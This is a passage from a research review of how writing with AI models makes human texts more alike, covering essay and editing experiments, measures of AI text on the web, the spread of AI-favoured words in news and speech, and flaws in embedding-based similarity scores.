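Surface rules also seem to leave most of a model's voice in place, since Sun and colleagues' classifier could still identify models that had to avoid lists and bold type. This suggests that a formatting rule does little to change a model's character or make it less recognisable. Conduct did change when the company or the researchers altered how agreeable a model was, as with the GPT-4o update and the warm models.

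A prompt rule that bans a style doesn't narrow a model's abilities, because the model's parameters stay the same and another prompt can bring the style back. Training does change the parameters, but a suppressed trait may survive it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* found that when the usual method could not extract a trait's vector from a model, a vector from a related fine-tuned version could still bring the trait out. A model may therefore be able to write in ways that researchers can bring out by steering it but that users who rely on its default style almost never see.

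An outside researcher could test a word ban directly, because Claude is available through the API without the app's prompt. They could ask one model the same thousand questions with and without the ban, then count the banned words and close substitutes such as "to be frank" or "the honest answer". Including questions that contain a false belief would show whether the ban also changed how willing the model was to disagree. If the substitutes became more common as the banned words disappeared, the model would be swapping one set of phrases for another. If the substitutes stayed flat and the model corrected as many false beliefs as before, the ban would have removed only filler.

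## What happens to a text written or edited with a model

A model's habits spread only if people keep them in what they send, publish or hand in. How much they keep depends partly on what they ask for, from a complete essay to a check of the commas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested both ends of that range, first by watching people write with a chatbot, then by having models edit essays that students had written before ChatGPT existed.

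### Writing an essay with a chatbot

The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. In the group with access, 28 people took less than 40% of their text from the model, including 12 who wouldn't let it write for them at all. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

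GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied and found the writing about as hard. Their essays contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

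Participants were randomly given access to the model, but they chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no firm view on money might be more likely both to take a neutral position and to let a chatbot write the essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure comes from comparing only the heavy users, about 27 people, with the control group. The loss of voice is easier to believe and less surprising, since the model wrote much of the text. People who used the model mainly for information or advice rated their essays about the same as the control group did, and their essays were about as varied.

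### Editing a finished draft

Editing allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can give every model the same drafts. In 2021, 86 university students wrote opinion pieces for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Researchers later gave those first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions ranging from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar.

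The researchers measured how far, and in what direction, each revision moved an essay's embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). The students' own revisions moved essays a little in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in much the same direction, into a region that contained no student essays. Requests to complete or expand an essay moved it furthest, but requests to correct only the grammar also moved it considerably.

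One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to fix the grammar, it changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the meaning. The edited version kept the conclusion that America was not ready but dropped the "perhaps".

Word counts also suggest that the models did more than fix mistakes. When told to make only necessary corrections, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives than the students' drafts had. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

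The evidence that grammar requests alter meaning has weaknesses. The experts had commented on claims and evidence as well as wording, so a model told to fix only grammar also received criticism of the content. This can't be the whole explanation, because the models changed the essays even more without the comments. Embeddings also mix meaning with style, as *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) points out, so part of the measured shift could be a change of tone. The essay study's claim that the models frequently changed a student's conclusion is supported mainly by examples, all on one subject.

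People might take more care when their reputation is at stake. To test this, the researchers looked at peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference that forbids AI-generated reviews. They chose about 9,000 papers with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed entirely to a model. The human reviews were 58% more likely to list clarity as a weakness, while the AI reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. The AI reviews also had higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point.

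### How the writer comes across

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on readers instead of on embeddings. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals as a rating from 0 to 100, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own 63% of the time.

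About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. With AI, the writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100), more informative (by 23.4) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5). They also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities rated. Most of the change in confidence came from writers who had seemed unusually unsure, who gained 18.3 points, while those who had already seemed very confident gained 2.6.

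Röttger and colleagues found that AI made opinions look stronger, while the essays on money became more neutral. The most likely reason is that the model always received the writer's position in the political study, whereas people writing about money could ask for an essay without giving theirs. A model may write a more forceful essay when it is given an opinion to argue for, and a balanced one otherwise. Either way, readers get a less accurate idea of what the writer thinks.

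### The average across experiments

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. A later version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at *d* = 0.334, meaning similarity was about a third of a standard deviation higher with AI. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI had no effect. The result held up in checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings.

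AI's tendency to make ideas more alike was stronger for constrained tasks, such as finding ways to improve public transport, than for open-ended ones, such as listing uses for a paperclip. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, de Rooij and Biskjaer found no strong evidence that the effect on writing differed from the effect on open-ended tasks or visual art. They found signs that ideas stay more alike after people stop using AI, but only a few studies had tested this.

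*Generative AI and Creativity*, an earlier meta-analysis by Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, of 0.86 standard deviations. The two estimates differ too much for either to reliably predict the effect on a particular task. De Rooij and Biskjaer also define homogenization as a loss of diversity in meanings, so their average is weak evidence of whether sentences and vocabulary are becoming more alike.

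### Suggestions, rewrites and shared ideas

Texts can become alike because writers accept a model's phrases, because a model rewrites their drafts, or because it gives them the same ideas. These causes affect different parts of a text.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes the best-known early experiment on accepted suggestions, in which Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with the feedback-trained InstructGPT. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike and less varied in vocabulary and content. In a later experiment with Indian and American writers, suggested completions also made texts more similar. Each accepted suggestion puts some of the model's wording into the text, so suggestions affect form directly.

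To measure how much of a model's wording survives in the final text, Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write short stories and another 400 write pitches for a camera, half of them with GPT-5 mini. They then counted the word sequences in each final text that had first appeared in the model's answers. Most people with access to the model kept either a lot of its text or very little. Stories by people who kept little were generally as varied as stories by people who had no AI, while stories by people who kept a lot were clearly more alike. The writers chose how much to keep, so part of this difference may come from differences between the people who made each choice.

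*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* shows what rewriting can do when the writer makes no choices. With no students taking part, GPT-5 mini revised 1,375 existing student essays under three prompts: improve the essay, strengthen its argument in specified ways, or rewrite it freely. GPT-5 then scored every essay on several aspects of structure and on overall quality. The average quality score rose from 2.7 out of 6 to between 4.2 and 4.7.

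| What GPT-5 scored | "Improve this essay" | Specific advice on the argument | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between and within paragraphs | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The percentages show how much the variance of the scores changed from the students' originals. Variance fell most in how well the essays held together. When the prompt was simply to improve the essay, the least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 out of 5 to 4.07, and the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12. The gap between the two groups shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. As with confidence in the political study, most of the convergence came from improvement in the weakest writing, which many teachers would welcome.

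The increases in the table are evidence against the claim that AI makes everything about writing more uniform. But the scores don't fully measure how much the texts differ. Two essays can both score 4 for cohesion and have nothing else in common. A wider spread of viewpoint scores means some essays now have many more viewpoints than others, but the added viewpoints could be the same in every essay. The result for abstract and concrete writing also depended on the subject, with essays becoming more varied on car-free cities and less varied on the US electoral college.

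People who write every sentence themselves can also end up with similar texts if they get ideas from a model. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), one group of writers could get one idea from GPT-4, another could get five, and a third got none. The AI ideas made stories better but more alike, probably because the model gave similar ideas to different writers, who could not see what the others received.

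This effect can be very small when a model only comments on a draft. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* analysed essays by 247 people, some of whom received short comments from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 as they wrote. The main points of different essays had an average similarity of 0.735 among people with no AI and 0.748 among those with one assistant. The difference was statistically significant, but few readers would notice it. The study compared only ideas, so it doesn't show whether the comments also made people's phrasing more alike.

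### Ways of working that keep more variety

The most effective method in these experiments was for people to change the model's text themselves. Most of Jo and Raghavan's participants asked for a complete draft at some point, and many of the first drafts for the story task opened with phrases such as "I woke up in". Measured by embeddings, these drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts. The final stories were about as varied in wording as those of unaided writers, but still more alike in meaning and style.

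The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study hardly edited at all, probably because they had less reason to. Jo and Raghavan paid bonuses, half for originality and half for technical quality. People who could earn a bonus for originality kept less of the model's text, and in the camera task their pitches were more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The story task showed the same trend, but it was too weak to rule out chance. The originality bonus slightly lowered technical quality. University applicants have a similar incentive to stand out, but a tenant writing about a boiler doesn't, so everyday messages probably keep more of the model's default style.

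Jo and Raghavan found that people with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text, and that their prompts were no more sophisticated than those of less experienced users.

A specific prompt can help with what it asks for. The prompt that asked for counterarguments and a stronger argument made the student essays vary more in depth, but it still removed 68% of the variation in cohesion. It also made the essays about 60% longer, so it wouldn't suit someone who only wants a tidier draft.

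The model also strays less when writers give it more of their own writing. In the political study, AI shifted readers' ratings by an average of 10.5 points when the model was given only a number from 0 to 100, and by 10.2 when it was given a list of reasons. When it was given the writer's full paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was asked to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was asked to rewrite it. *PersonaMail* (2026) extends this approach with a tool that learns how a user writes emails.

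Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the warning had no reliable effect. Those writers edited and chose the AI paragraphs about as often as before. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either. Training a separate reward model to pick the most faithful of several drafts did reduce it, but writers liked the results less. A company that trains its assistant on what users prefer would therefore have little reason to adopt this method.

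Giving people more varied ideas can help too. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* gave some writers both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each with a different role, such as raising counterarguments or checking the evidence. The similarity between their essays was 0.737, almost the same as without AI. The improvement over a single assistant could be due to chance (*p* = 0.065), and people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) had a model write 300 story plots as ten different characters. People who drew on these plots wrote stories as varied as those of people who had none. This suggests that Doshi and Hauser's stories were similar because the AI ideas behind them were alike.

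### Whether newer models behave the same way

Experiments with models ranging from InstructGPT in 2022 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 have found that people's texts become more alike when they use a model. The experiments used different tasks and measures, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is growing or shrinking. None of them had people write with Claude Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, whose system prompts discourage some of the best-known AI mannerisms. Banning a word like "genuinely" might make the similarity harder to notice, but it wouldn't stop a model from giving two students the same counterargument.

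Switching to another company's model seems to matter less than one might expect. In the political study, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT shifted readers' ratings by almost identical amounts, and their significant effects never went in opposite directions. The models that edited the 2021 essays differed more. GPT-5 mini changed the meaning most and Claude Haiku least, though Haiku's general revisions still replaced far more of the students' vocabulary than the students' own revisions did.

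Many of these experiments used small, cheap models, and a larger one might be better at fixing only the grammar when told to. But many people use small models, including everyone with a free Gemini account, so these results may describe everyday writing better than tests of the most capable models would.

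## Whether published writing has become more alike

Experiments show that people's texts become more alike when they write with a model, but published writing also includes the work of people who don't use one or who rewrite its output. Counting AI-written pages, or words that AI models use unusually often, shows how far a model's style has spread. It is harder to measure whether published writing has become more alike, and most of the disagreement is about how to measure it.

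### How much of the web involves AI

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 490,000 English-language pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, collected between January 2021 and July 2026. A detection program found signs that AI had written or substantially edited 10% of the pages in the latest sample. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%.

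*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 35% of newly published English pages were AI-generated by mid-2025, based on a sample from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated a share of about 24% for August 2026, based on more than five million pages in all languages.

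| Study | Pages it counts | Date | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, old and new | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published English pages | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Old and new pages in all languages, with at least 500 characters of main text | August 2026 | about 24% |

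The gap between 10% and 35% exists mostly because many pages predate ChatGPT. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages and wrongly flags about 1% of older ones, an overall share of 10% means that roughly a quarter of all pages are newer than ChatGPT. This check is rough because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center, which ran the study, warns that these pages aren't a random subset of the web.

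Likely reasons for the gap between 10% and 24% are that Visokay and colleagues corrected for AI text that detectors miss, weighted their sample to match the whole archive, and left out very short pages such as login screens. Old pages can't explain the gap, because both figures include them. Nor can the addition of other languages, which should have lowered the estimate because AI text is more common in English.

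These figures count every page equally, however many people read it. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as those of small businesses, but on 11.6% of pages from the sites with the most. In early 2026, Bestvater and colleagues found it on about 9% of .com pages and 1% of .edu and .gov pages. The share of AI text in what people read is therefore probably lower than its share of the web. But it has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from under 5 a year in the two years before.

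### The spread of AI's favourite words

Bestvater and colleagues also counted some well-known marks of AI style on pages dated after ChatGPT's launch.

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.79 | 4.20 | 11.19 |
| Oxford commas | 34.04 | 42.57 | 55.51 |
| AI-typical words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.94 | 21.42 | 26.02 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 |

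The use of em dashes nearly doubled, with almost all of the increase coming after 2024. The use of AI-typical words more than doubled, but most of that increase came during 2023. The early 2023 figures may be unreliable, because pages in that sample could be at most a few months old and there can't have been many of them.

The change extends beyond English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, split up to 100,000 news sentences per language in half, had GPT-4.1 mini complete them, and compared the completions with the originals. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 completions, while the journalists had used it in 16 of the originals. Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model overused most in each language through published news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while a comparison set of words that the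 model and journalists used equally often became 4.5% less common.

The change varied widely between languages. Use of the AI words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. It rose by 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell by 33% in Persian, 30% in Japanese and 22% in Korean. The figures for individual languages are much less reliable than the overall pattern, because the archive's mix of news sites changes from year to year and Juzek had no way to correct for this. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise shrinks to 9.9%.

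Verbs meaning "emphasize" were among the model's favourite words in 24 of the 34 languages. According to *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), such overlap would be expected if models learn which words to favour from mostly English preference data and then favour their equivalents in other languages. The overlap doesn't mean that the languages themselves are becoming more similar.

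Lists of AI words also go out of date. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* covers all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23 in the same years. Researchers may have learned that "delve" gives away AI use, so its decline alone doesn't show that they stopped using AI.

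None of these counts measures whether writing has become more alike. If one page in ten starts using far more dashes than the other nine, pages vary more in their use of dashes than before.

### Whether texts differ less from one another

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested for homogenization directly. Their study, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026, uses more than 880,000 texts. Most come from three sources:

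- 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people answer creative prompts
- 379,583 local news articles from Patch, an American site with thousands of contributors
- 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint repository arXiv

The researchers scored each text on five features of its complexity. Four measure vocabulary, including the share of distinct words and the number of words that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of each feature across texts (how widely the scores were spread) and averaged the five variances. A fall in this average means the texts had become more alike in complexity. The measure does not capture tone, dialect or choice of words, so the texts could still differ in those ways.

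They then fitted a model that separates the trend before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, any jump at the launch, and any change in the trend afterwards.

| Source | Variance before the launch | Immediate change | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Already falling | None detected | Fell almost three times as fast |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | None detected | Fell |
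| Patch articles | Rose slightly | Large drop | Fell slightly |

The trend turned downwards, or became steeper, in all three sources. This is the best evidence so far that published writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT's launch. The large drop at Patch is harder to interpret, because ChatGPT could have caused an immediate fall only if many contributors adopted it almost at once. The Patch data also end only a year after the launch, and the later decline there is barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

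In a second test, Sourati and colleagues checked whether the share of AI-written texts in past months helped to predict the variance, beyond what past variance predicted. It did for arXiv, with a lag of five months, and for Reddit, with a lag of 20 months, but not for Patch. They suggest that Patch's editors may have limited the effect. The Reddit result is weaker than its *p*-value of 0.002 implies, because using 20 past months of both series means estimating 41 numbers from 62 months of data. Even a sound result of this kind shows only that the share of AI-written texts tends to change before the variance does.

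### What happens when a model does the rewriting

Many things changed after 2022, so Sourati and colleagues also ran an experiment in which three models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table shows how much the variance in complexity changed under two of the prompts, calculated from the published variances.

| Model | Rephrase: arXiv | Rephrase: Reddit | Improve grammar: arXiv | Improve grammar: Reddit |
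|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −31% | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −16% | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | −50% | +23% | −24% |

Ten of the twelve changes are statistically significant reductions, and nearly all of those fall within the 21% to 50% that the study reports as its main result. The other two are for Gemini's rephrased stories and Llama's grammar corrections of abstracts. Llama's corrections made the abstracts more varied, an increase that narrowly missed significance on the study's main test but was outside the range of chance under a second method. The grammar prompt also invited any other necessary revisions, so it gave the models more freedom than a request only to fix mistakes would.

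All three models are old, so the result shows how early assistants affected writing during the period the time series covers. A current model could narrow the range more or less than they did.

The rewritten texts kept most of their meaning. On a scale where identical texts score 1, 87% of rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original, and four of the researchers who compared 20 pairs by eye found hardly any differences. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a rewrite is faithful, because changing "do not outweigh" to "outweigh" reverses a claim while leaving nearly every word in place.

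### What a text reveals about its author

Sourati and colleagues also tested how much a text's style still reveals about its writer after the text is rewritten. They used texts by people whose traits they knew, including speeches by members of Congress, student essays and Facebook posts. They trained classifiers to predict each trait from the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions.

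The classifiers' average F1 score fell by about six points out of 100. F1 is higher when a classifier finds more of the right cases and raises fewer false alarms. The drop is larger than it sounds because the classifiers weren't very accurate to begin with. The last column shows how much of their advantage over random guessing they lost.

| Trait | F1, original | F1, rewritten | F1, random guessing | Advantage lost |
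|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The classifiers also erred in consistent directions, more often misjudging the author of a rewritten text as older, male, a Democrat or less empathetic. Human readers might make similar mistakes, but the study tested only programs.

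Part of the loss may come from the method, because the classifiers were trained only on original texts. Training new classifiers on rewritten texts would show whether the models had removed the clues or moved them to other features of the text.

The study's account of which clues disappear should also be read with care, because it counts a link between word use and a trait as lost if the link was statistically significant before rewriting but not afterwards. Some of these links did weaken a lot. Women used more negative emotion words than men, for example, and rewriting shrank that difference by almost two thirds. But the correlation between extraversion and pronouns also counts as lost, though it only fell from 0.064 to 0.055. Other links survived intact, including the one between neuroticism and negative emotion words.

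### Convergence that began before ChatGPT

The arXiv abstracts were already becoming more alike before 2022, and two other studies of academic English point to an early start as well.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, tested how well two models could identify authors' native languages from abstracts written in English. The models chose from eight options, including American and British English, Japanese and French, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The better model was right for 73% of papers published up to 2015 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of that decline had happened by 2016 to 2022, when neural machine translation became widely available. The further decline after ChatGPT was too small to distinguish from chance.

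This is good evidence that earlier tools had already removed some traces of people's native languages, but weaker evidence that chatbots have added little. Each period has only 400 abstracts, so the test could easily miss a real drop of five points. Utami and Sasano also inferred native languages from authors' names and workplaces. When they had recent models rewrite the abstracts, the program's performance fell by more than it had between the periods, so the traces could fade further as more authors use such models.

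Japanese, Korean and British English became harder to recognise, and one model mostly misclassified British papers as American. Chinese and French didn't follow the general decline. The changes weren't all towards native English. European authors once used "a" and "the" much more than East Asian authors did, but after ChatGPT their use fell towards the East Asian level.

The CHI papers show similar timing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* measures shared phrasing as the percentage of four-word sequences that appear in at least two papers. That share stayed between 0.37% and 0.41% for a decade, rose to between 0.42% and 0.45% from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise began three conferences before authors could have written their papers with ChatGPT, so something else must have started it. AI may have prolonged the rise, but it ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

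The same analysis found that vocabulary had become more varied and presents this as evidence against homogenization. *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization* (Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich, 2025) took a similar approach to about 62,000 news articles. AI-typical words rose from 0.23% of the text in 2018 to 0.35% in 2024, but one measure of lexical diversity increased and two others barely changed.

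These measures describe variety within single texts, though, which can increase while writers become more alike. Sourati and colleagues found that the average complexity of texts rose after ChatGPT's release while the variance between texts in the same data fell.

### Wording and meaning

Published texts can become more alike in style without their ideas converging. Burtch (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* by studying computer code, where the same method can appear under different names and layouts. The data are 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine learning competitions on the website Kaggle between 2019 and 2026.

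One example is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that they can repeat a result exactly. Almost any number will do, but many choose 42, a joke from the novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Before ChatGPT, the share of seeded programs that used 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month. Afterwards it grew by about 1.2 points a month, an increase in the rate that Burtch puts at 0.92 points. By May 2026 the share had reached 91.9%.

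The average distance between two whole programs entered in the same competition was stable before ChatGPT. It then shrank by a total of about 9% by mid-2026 when measured by surface wording, but did not change significantly when measured by a program that represents what code is meant to do. The wording converged most in routine parts, such as variable names and the commands that load data or draw charts. Calls to the machine learning algorithms themselves did not converge.

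Burtch concludes that AI has standardized how contestants express their solutions, but not their strategies. The evidence about strategies is weaker. The margin of error for the trend in meaning is wide enough that variety in meaning could have declined as fast as variety in wording. In a separate comparison, competitions with more AI-written code had entries that were closer in meaning, though the effect was half as large as for wording. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating each other, which gives them a reason to try different strategies.

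Dolezal and colleagues found that web pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47). The correlation for similarity in writing style was only 0.24 and could have been due to chance. But 83% of the American adults surveyed in the study thought that AI was replacing individual styles with a uniform voice.

The style result doesn't show that those people are wrong. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5, a range that includes the correlation for meaning. AI text also became more common almost every month, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period would correlate with it.

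Burtch's explanation for the code may account for some of the difference between these studies. When people tell a model which algorithm to use but leave the variable names to it, the names converge. Many web pages may instead come from one-line prompts, which leave the ideas to the model as well.

### When a similarity score measures length

Several of these studies measure meaning with embeddings. The usual score for a collection is the average similarity between pairs of texts, and it can rise just because the texts get longer.

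A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a program turns each word into a list of numbers and averages them to represent the whole text. Each word's numbers have a part that all words share and a random part of its own. In a long text the random parts mostly cancel out, which leaves the shared part. If the two parts are equally large, the expected similarity between two unrelated texts of *n* words is about:

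similarity = 1 / (1 + 1/*n*)

For 10-word texts this gives 0.91, and for 150-word texts 0.99, though neither pair has anything in common.

In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found the same problem in real data. They took 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words and cut them to different lengths. With one widely used program, the average similarity was 0.904 for the first 10 words and 0.968 for the first 150. That rise of 0.064 was eight times as large as the effect in an earlier study by Liu, which had suggested that conservatives on Reddit began to sound more alike after ChatGPT.

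Comment length explained most of that effect. Conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Similarity fell along with length and then levelled off, which appeared as a rise in the statistical model. To test this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any year and either political side. The random comments reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals. When Liu and Shu compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer significant.

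A change in length can also make writing appear to converge when it hasn't. On Super User, a technical question-and-answer site, answers grew from 103 words to 109 after ChatGPT's release, and the similarity score rose by 1.62 standard deviations. Random answers of matching length produced a rise of 1.90, so the change in length accounts for the whole increase.

The severity of the problem depends on the program and the design of the study. One program trained to compare sentences scored the shortened comments between 0.125 and 0.151, with no steady rise, but another of the same type was badly affected. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies of homogenization and judged that length could distort the results of 6 of the 12 that compared different periods, and 4 of the other 19. When they measured the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment again with three different programs, the AI-assisted stories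 were still more alike.

A common correction called centring subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding before comparing them. It reversed the result for Doshi and Hauser's stories, making the AI-assisted ones look more varied. According to Liu and Shu, only one of the 12 studies over time, Burtch's, uses centring, which is another reason to be cautious about that study's finding on meaning. Dolezal and colleagues' finding that web pages have become more similar in meaning also needs a check for the effect of paragraph length, since AI may write longer or shorter paragraphs than people do.

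Sourati and colleagues' main result doesn't rely on embeddings, but text length could affect it in another way. The share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer, because more words repeat. If Reddit stories had become more uniform in length, their scores would have moved closer together even if nobody's style had changed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing equal amounts of text, as in the CHI analysis, which measured shared phrasing in the first 2,000 words of 25 papers from each year.

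## Whether people take up a model's words in speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than web pages that people have taken up the words models use often, because a model may have written the page. If people start saying "delve" more often when they talk without a script, the word has entered their vocabulary, at least for a while. People pick up words from broadcasts, so they may well pick some up from chatbots too.

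Academic talks are not always a good test, because academics often speak from notes that ChatGPT may have helped to write. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, found that "delve" became more common in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. They then looked for the same change in podcasts, where people usually talk more freely. The July 2026 version of their study covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 episodes.

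### Finding unscripted conversation

The researchers started with about 1.4 million English-language episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept an episode only if a ten-minute stretch from the middle had at least two speakers and at least four exchanges between them. This removed monologues but not scripted interviews, so they also trained a program to recognise unscripted talk. They trained it on 399 episodes that three people had rated by listening for fillers, repetitions, hesitations and self-corrections, which are common when people speak without a script. The program was right about 90% of the time on episodes it hadn't trained on.

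This filter probably lets some scripted speech through. It checks only about 12 minutes from the middle of each episode, but the word counts appear to cover whole episodes, which average 54 minutes. If a host reads an AI-drafted introduction ("today we delve into...") and then chats freely, the episode still counts as containing "delve".

### What "delve" would have done without ChatGPT

"Delve" might have become more common even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. To estimate how common it would have become, Yakura and colleagues used the synthetic control method, comparing "delve" with a weighted mix of other words. An earlier study used the same method to compare smoking in California, after the state introduced a tobacco control programme, with smoking in a weighted mix of other states.

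1. For each month, calculate the share of episodes that contain "delve", "delving" or another form of the word.
2. Find 100 comparison words whose use followed the most similar path in the six years before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Leave out the 20 words closest to "delve" in meaning, because ChatGPT may have affected them too, and any word that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses.
3. Give each comparison word a weight, so that the mix matches "delve" as closely as possible before the launch. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Five words got 82% of the total: "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars".
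4. Follow the same mix after the launch. It serves as the counterfactual, an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. If the mix predicts 1% of episodes and "delve" occurs in 1.44%, the estimated effect is 44%.
5. Repeat the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words. If many of them also drift far from their own mixes after the launch, the gap for "delve" is probably noise.

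In science and technology podcasts, speakers used "delve" about 44% more often 13 to 18 months after the launch than would be expected without it (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). None of the 100 comparison words differed as sharply from its own expected frequency, which gives a *p*-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 comparisons.

The method assumes that neither ChatGPT nor anything else unusual changed how often people used the comparison words. If the mix includes "Mars", a quiet year in space exploration could lower the mix's frequency and exaggerate the rise of "delve". But the plain rate of "delve" per word spoken also rose by a factor of about 1.5, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the mix. Leaving out the ten podcasts that used the word most made no difference.

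### Other words that ChatGPT favours

A single word could be a passing fad, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 3,535 words. They had three GPT models edit scientific abstracts written by people, and ranked the words by how much the models favoured them. Of the top 36 words, 28 became more common relative to their counterfactuals after the launch, 13 of them clearly. Two words became clearly less common by the same measure. One was "underscore", which was still spreading in CHI papers in 2026, so a word can spread in writing without spreading in speech.

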